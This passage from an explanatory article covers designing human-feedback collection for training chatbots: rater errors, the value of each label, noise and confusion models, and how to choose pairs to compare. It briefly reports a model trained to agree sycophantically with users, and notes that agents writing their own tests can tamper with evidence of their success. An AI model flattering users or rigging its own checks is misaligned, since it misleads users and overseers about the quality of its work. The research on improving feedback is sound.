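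Replacing raters with an AI judge can introduce new shared errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose rubrics emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. This model agreed inappropriately with users about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played down those qualities. The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to have this effect, so the result shows that a rubric can encourage sycophancy but not that most rubrics do.

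### People who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers when they know that an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants who were told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than other participants did, even when they would not benefit from the AI's later behaviour. Many continued to do so in a later session, after the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train it.

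By rejecting unfair offers, these participants gave up money to teach the AI to be fair. Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to learn. Their responses may be better feedback than ordinary play if the AI should make fair offers, but they are misleading if it should predict what people normally accept. In the second case, collecting more responses does not correct the problem, because many people change their behaviour in the same direction.

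The role a developer gives raters may have a similar effect. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF imagined they had written the user's request, while people who vote in Chatbot Arena ask their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences help explain why the preference for agreement varied so much between datasets. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so testing this explanation would require giving the same pairs to people in each role.

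## Designing a feedback collection from these findings

Raters' mistakes depend on what a developer asks them, what they can see and what role they think they have. These are hard to change once collection has started, because a developer cannot simply pool judgements that people made under different instructions. It is cheaper to settle them beforehand, in roughly this order:

1. State what the feedback has to decide.
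2. Choose the judgement: an outcome, an action or a value.
3. Choose the format and how much of the work to show.
4. Run a pilot with repeated items and items with known answers.
5. Fit a model of the errors that the pilot reveals.
6. Spend the budget on the labels that add most for their price.

The first step, which is easy to skip, is to decide what question the feedback must answer. Comparisons can show which of two answers a chatbot should give, but they cannot show whether an answer is safe to send, since the better of the two may still be dangerous. One test of the question is whether the project's own staff agree on how to answer it, because contractors cannot learn a standard that the staff have not agreed on. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes a language project whose researchers agreed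 with one another on only 60% of a small sample of items.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to advise people on household repairs and needs feedback on which of two answers is more likely to get a dripping tap fixed. Raters could read both answers and predict which will work, which is a value judgement. Or testers could follow each answer on identical taps while raters watch the results, which is an outcome judgement. A comparison suits this question, with separate options for a tie and "can't tell". The developer shows raters each answer in full, because they couldn't tell from a fragment whether the answer leaves out a step such as turning off the water.

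For the pilot, the developer uses pairs of answers that many testers have already tried, so it knows which answer in each pair is better. Raters pick the better answer 80% of the time when they see outcomes and 60% when they predict them. Raters who see outcomes can still be wrong, because a slow leak may not show on a video and a skilled tester may succeed despite poor advice.

A label's accuracy, p, determines how much information it carries. If either answer is equally likely to be better and raters err equally often in both directions, the amount in bits is

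I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A label that is always right carries 1 bit and a guess carries none. At 80% accuracy a label carries 0.278 bits, and at 60% only 0.029, so one outcome label is worth about ten value labels. The best purchase then depends on the price. With $6,000 to spend, the developer could buy any of these:

| Kind of label | Price per label | Number of labels | Total information |
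|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the text | $1 | 6,000 | 174 bits |
| Outcome, if tests are cheap | $6 | 1,000 | 278 bits |
| Outcome, if tests are expensive | $12 | 500 | 139 bits |

These totals assume that the developer collects one label per pair and trains a reward model on all the labels together. Extra labels on the same pair add less information because they partly repeat what the developer already knows. The developer would need 17 predictions on a single pair for the majority vote to be right 80% of the time.

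If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Their errors will not be independent if all three watch the same video of a lucky repair, so each rater should see a different test.

Now suppose that every rater misjudges the same 30% of the pairs, for instance because a bad tap repair holds for a day and fails within a week. If raters are right 80% of the time on the other pairs, one rater is right on 56% of all pairs and a majority of three on 63%. Adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 70%, so the developer would do better to spend the money on filming the taps a week later.

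#### What the pilot can and cannot settle

A small pilot gives only a rough idea of how much information weak labels carry. If raters predict 60 of 100 known pairs correctly, the estimate is about 0.03 bits per label, but the margin of error on their accuracy is about 10 points. Their true accuracy could be 50%, in which case the labels carry no information, or 70%, in which case each carries 0.12 bits, four times the estimate. With 400 pairs the margin shrinks to about 5 points, but each label could still carry anywhere from 0.007 to 0.066 bits.

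The average can also hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose half the questions are about plumbing and half are about electrical work, and raters predict correctly 75% of the time on plumbing and 45% on electrical work. The average is still 60%, but each plumbing label carries 0.19 bits of information, more than six times as much as a label that is right 60% of the time. The developer should buy predictions about plumbing and find another source for electrical work, such as electricians.

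Known-answer items show how often raters are wrong, and repeated items help explain why. Raters who make the same wrong choice twice probably share a misunderstanding or a habit, which clearer instructions or better evidence might correct. If raters change their answers, the developer is more likely to need an easier question or more labels.

### When a prediction is still worth buying

Outcome labels sometimes arrive too late to use. If a developer wants to know whether a repair lasts ten years, they will probably have replaced the chatbot before they find out. In such cases a prediction is more useful than the outcome, even if it carries only 0.03 bits of information.

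Outcomes may also be unsafe to produce. For example, a tester shouldn't follow doubtful instructions for rewiring a fuse box to find out whether they work. An electrician can instead judge whether each step is sound. This is an action judgement, and it may require less forecasting than predicting the result. Predictions and action judgements are also safer than outcome feedback when the system can tamper with the evidence of its own success, as agents that write their own tests can.

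Where outcomes are safe and quick to observe, a developer can collect both predictions and outcomes for the same items and measure how accurate the predictions are. This measurement applies best to similar items. Raters who can predict which tap repairs will work may not be able to do the same for fuse box repairs, and the developer will have no fuse box outcomes to check their predictions against.

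Weak labels are worth buying only if their errors are mostly random, since buying more of them does not correct errors that raters share.

### A separate noise level for each kind of feedback

A developer who combines outcomes and predictions needs to tell the learning method that one is more reliable. The usual way is to add a number, β, to the logistic formula:

P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(s₁ − s₂))

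People choose at random when β is 0 and pick the higher-scoring option more reliably as β rises. When the scores differ by 1, people pick the higher-scoring option 80% of the time if β is 1.39 and 60% of the time if β is 0.41.

Suppose two raters predict that answer A will fix the tap, while a third, who has seen the results, picks answer B. If the predictions are 60% accurate, each multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5. If the third rater's label is 80% accurate, it divides the odds by 4. Starting from even odds, this gives 2.25 to 4, or a 36% chance that A is better. Treating all three labels as 80% accurate would put that chance at 80% and train the chatbot to prefer the answer that is probably worse.

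A developer who cannot measure β should guess low. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that, in simulations with small grid tasks, overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. If β is set high and a person makes a mistake, the system treats that choice as almost impossible under the true goal, so it adopts a false goal that explains the choice. The true goal is among the best explanations at any β if the person never makes a mistake.

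Underestimating β is riskier when the system also decides what kind of feedback to request, because a system that underestimates how reliably people answer comparisons may ask for too few of them. In one simulation where comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, using the correct values of β to choose the next question improved the results considerably.

#### Evidence from people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people on the grid tasks. The researchers told participants which goal to pursue, so they could measure mistakes directly. Each participant gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. The researchers estimated β from four goals and used that estimate to infer the fifth.

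Compared with setting β to 1 throughout, this improved what the system learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Because the researchers had made the controls slippery to make demonstrations difficult, the study doesn't show that people generally demonstrate less reliably than they compare. It does show that a few items with a known goal can be enough to detect a large difference in reliability. In the repair example, the pairs that testers have already tried serve as these items.

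Whether demonstrations or comparisons are the better feedback to collect can depend on how reliable people are, even if β is the same for both. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were highly reliable, and comparisons when they were not. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from every possible way of doing it, and a careless choice from so many may reveal little. A comparison offers only two options, and the system can pick two that differ in a way that matters.

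### A confusion matrix for each rater

Raters differ from one another as well. Huang and colleagues, whose method estimates preferences and reliability together, describe each rater with a *confusion matrix*. This is a table of how often the rater gives each answer when the first response is truly better, when the two are equal and when the second is better. An illustrative matrix for a cautious rater might be:

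| True preference | Rater picks first | Rater calls a tie | Rater picks second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Equal | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second is better | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The researchers summarise a rater by averaging the three percentages for correct answers, which gives 67% for the cautious rater. A rater who was right 67% of the time in every row, with errors split evenly between the two wrong answers, would get the same score. But the cautious rater is 12 times as likely to pick the first response when it is better as when the second is better, while the other rater is only four times as likely.

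Huang and colleagues use the full matrices to infer which response people prefer, but only the summary scores to weight each pair in training. The weights therefore don't reflect the difference between these two raters.

They trained small models on two of the datasets described earlier, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With Llama-3-8B and MultiPref, their method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test with difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain did not require estimating anyone's reliability. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, their method slightly lowered the win rate on the same test, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

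Much of the method's effect may come from removing doubtful pairs. The method classified 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% when every rater's vote counted equally, and the researchers excluded ties from training.

A developer who wants to use this kind of method needs to give each rater enough items to judge and a permanent anonymous number. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, but those who labelled only a few pairs often received very low reliability scores because there was too little data to estimate the scores properly. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a substitute. If different people filled the same position for different pairs, the matrix for that position mixes their habits.

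### When the model of the rater is wrong

A noise level or a confusion matrix describes how often people err, but a developer also has to assume why they err. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a system that was given the person's bias with one that treated the person's mistakes as ordinary random errors. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the biases themselves.

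Suppose raters prefer fixing a leaking tap quickly with tape to fixing it more slowly with a new washer, because they don't think about next month. A system designed to account for this short-sightedness can infer only that they like quick repairs, but one designed on the assumption that they considered next month will infer that they don't mind if the tap starts leaking again.

Estimating β can make up for some biases but not others. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped when people were short-sighted or paid most attention to the most intense moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good results. A low β makes the system give these overoptimistic people's feedback less weight, but that feedback still pushes it towards risky choices.

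No model of people will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can ruin the inferred reward in the worst case. They also identify assumptions under which the harm is limited, so that a better model of people guarantees a better inferred reward. Their tests included demonstrations from ten people.

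A developer cannot easily verify those assumptions for a chatbot, but can instead fit several plausible error models to the same feedback and check whether they lead to the same preferred answers. Where the results differ, the developer can buy outcome labels for those items and keep the model that predicts those labels best. This catches errors only on the kinds of item where the developer can get outcomes.

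### Combining several kinds of feedback

Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations each leave something out, so combining them might give a developer a fuller picture. In theory, though, comparisons alone can reveal a lot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they can rule out more mistaken reward functions than demonstrations or corrections can. A correction compares two ways of continuing from the same starting point, whereas a rater can compare any two runs, including ones that start in different places. The proof assumes that every comparison is correct and considers all possible pairs, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback is best for a small budget and fallible raters.

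Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine four kinds by assuming that they all come from the same underlying reward function, R:

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(stops | R)

Each term has its own error model. For example, the model for ratings allows the gap between a 3 and a 4 to be wider than the gap between a 4 and a 5. The developer does not have to decide by hand how much each kind of feedback should count.

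A *stop* is when a supervisor halts the system because it is doing badly. The researchers assume that the chance of a stop at any step grows with the shortfalls of the actions so far:

P(stop) = 1 − e^(−λ × total shortfall)

The number λ measures how strict the supervisor is. Older mistakes can count for less. In the delivery van example, each wrong turn has a shortfall of 2. If λ is 0.1, the supervisor has an 18% chance of stopping the van after one wrong turn and, if the first still counts in full, a 33% chance after a second.

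This formula treats stops as judgements of regret, but the researchers' formula for comparisons uses the total reward of each run. The van experiments suggest that people comparing short clips also judge by something closer to regret. A developer could replace the comparison formula and keep the rest of the method.

Multiplying the terms also assumes that errors in one kind of feedback are independent of errors in another. A rater who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake in ratings and comparisons, and the method will count that mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

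#### What simulated feedback shows

Baur and colleagues report that learning from several kinds of feedback together worked better than learning from any single kind, in tests with simulated feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) had earlier found more mixed results in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also using simulated feedback. They compared six kinds in ten environments, mostly simulated robots and motorway driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions.

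Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and the two based on descriptions generally did best. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind on one robot but did no better than the average single kind on another.

Metz and colleagues leave tests with human feedback to future work, so these results do not show which kind of feedback people give best. The researchers calculated descriptions by averaging the true rewards of similar situations, but few people could say what a group of robot positions is worth to one decimal place. They took demonstrations from agents that had already mastered the task. When they added comparable amounts of random error to each kind of feedback, descriptions lost little accuracy, while ratings and comparisons lost more. People's errors probably differ in size between kinds, which could easily reverse that order.

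In direct comparisons, systems trained on real feedback can perform nearly as well as those trained on simulated feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of two simulated robots, and systems trained on their ratings performed slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. However, people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true scores, which a simulated rater would not do. A test with eight people and one kind of feedback is too small to show that simulations can replace a pilot.

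A second kind of feedback is most likely to help a developer when it provides information that the first cannot. In the repair example, ratings could show whether the better answer is good enough to send. Adding corrections as well would take more of the raters' time, and the simulations don't establish that the combination would be better.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A set of 100 answers has 4,950 possible pairs, and most are not worth paying people to compare. If one answer has already beaten many good ones and another has lost to many bad ones, comparing them will probably add no new information.

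Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared eight ways of choosing pairs and calculating scores. Their best method for limited budgets works in rounds, like a chess tournament in which players meet others with similar results. After each round, it favours pairs with a high value of

p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

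The researchers simulated the judges and gave each of 100 items a true score, then measured how closely the estimated scores matched the true ones. The usual approach, random pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat their method. They say their method needed about 86% fewer, which implies that it used about 2,500. Elsewhere, they say that the methods in their test with few comparisons used around 550, so it is unclear how large the reduction is at that number, even in simulation.

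The benefit may be smaller with real raters, because the method selects close matches and people change their minds most often on close choices, as the kidney experiments showed. The formula also can't distinguish even matches where the developer doesn't yet know which item is better, and a comparison would help, from those where the items are known to be equally good, and another comparison would be wasted. A fuller calculation would estimate how much the answer is expected to change the estimated scores. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which choosing questions by expected information produced easier questions than another common method did.

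Choosing pairs in rounds also makes each round wait for the previous one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people may take from seconds to minutes to answer, and that one of the training runs by Christiano and colleagues went wrong when a rater did not keep to the usual schedule. A developer with many raters in different time zones might prefer to start with random pairs, which can all be prepared in advance, and use later rounds for the items still in doubt. Some random pairs are worth keeping throughout, because measuring accuracy only on the hardest pairs will make raters look less accurate than they are.

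### Running the collection

Simulated raters don't get tired, so simulations usually measure effort by the number of labels. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend measuring raters' time as well, since a format that needs fewer labels may take longer for each one. In one study they cite, people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one option. Participants found the slider slightly harder to use than a simple choice, but the system learned significantly more from it.

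The order of items can also distort the results. If every electrical question comes at the end of a session, fatigue will make people look worse at judging electrical work. A terrible answer can make the next one seem better than it is. Shuffling the items separately for each rater keeps these effects from always falling on the same items, though it doesn't remove them.

Paying people more may not make them more careful. Kaufmann and colleagues report that several studies found no improvement from performance bonuses, and that higher wages sometimes produced more labels but not better ones. Guidelines generally help, but their examples can influence all later ratings. If every good answer in the guidelines is long, raters may learn to prefer long answers.

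The interface also has to show raters enough to judge the behaviour accurately. In one early project, raters watched a robot on flat video and could not judge depth, so the reward model learned the wrong behaviour. A second camera angle might have prevented this.

In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues describe every judgement as depending on the state of the person, the interface and the system at the time. With almost no effort, the developer can record the time of day, the version of the instructions, what the screen displayed and which version of the chatbot wrote the answers. If accuracy on the known-answer items falls halfway through the collection, the developer can use these records to check whether the raters or the answers changed. The developer should therefore keep adding known-answer and repeated items after the pilot, particularly as training produces new kinds of answers.

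### Where developers still use people

In publications from 2025 and 2026, AI developers describe using human judgements alongside automatic checks and AI graders. Automatic checks can supply the feedback for tasks such as mathematics, but Nvidia still paid people to compare open-ended answers for HelpSteer3-Preference.

OpenAI used both professionals and an automated grader for GDPval, but GDPval tested finished systems, so it does not show how OpenAI supplied feedback during training. Anthropic's users add human judgements when they rate their conversations.

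These publications do not say how much of a chatbot's training depends on people and how much on AI graders or automatic checks. Kaufmann and colleagues noted in 2023 that the number of raters behind ChatGPT was not public, and that many research papers did not say whom they had asked for feedback. An outsider cannot estimate how reliable the feedback a developer collected was without knowing who the raters were, what they saw and how often they gave the same judgment when asked again.
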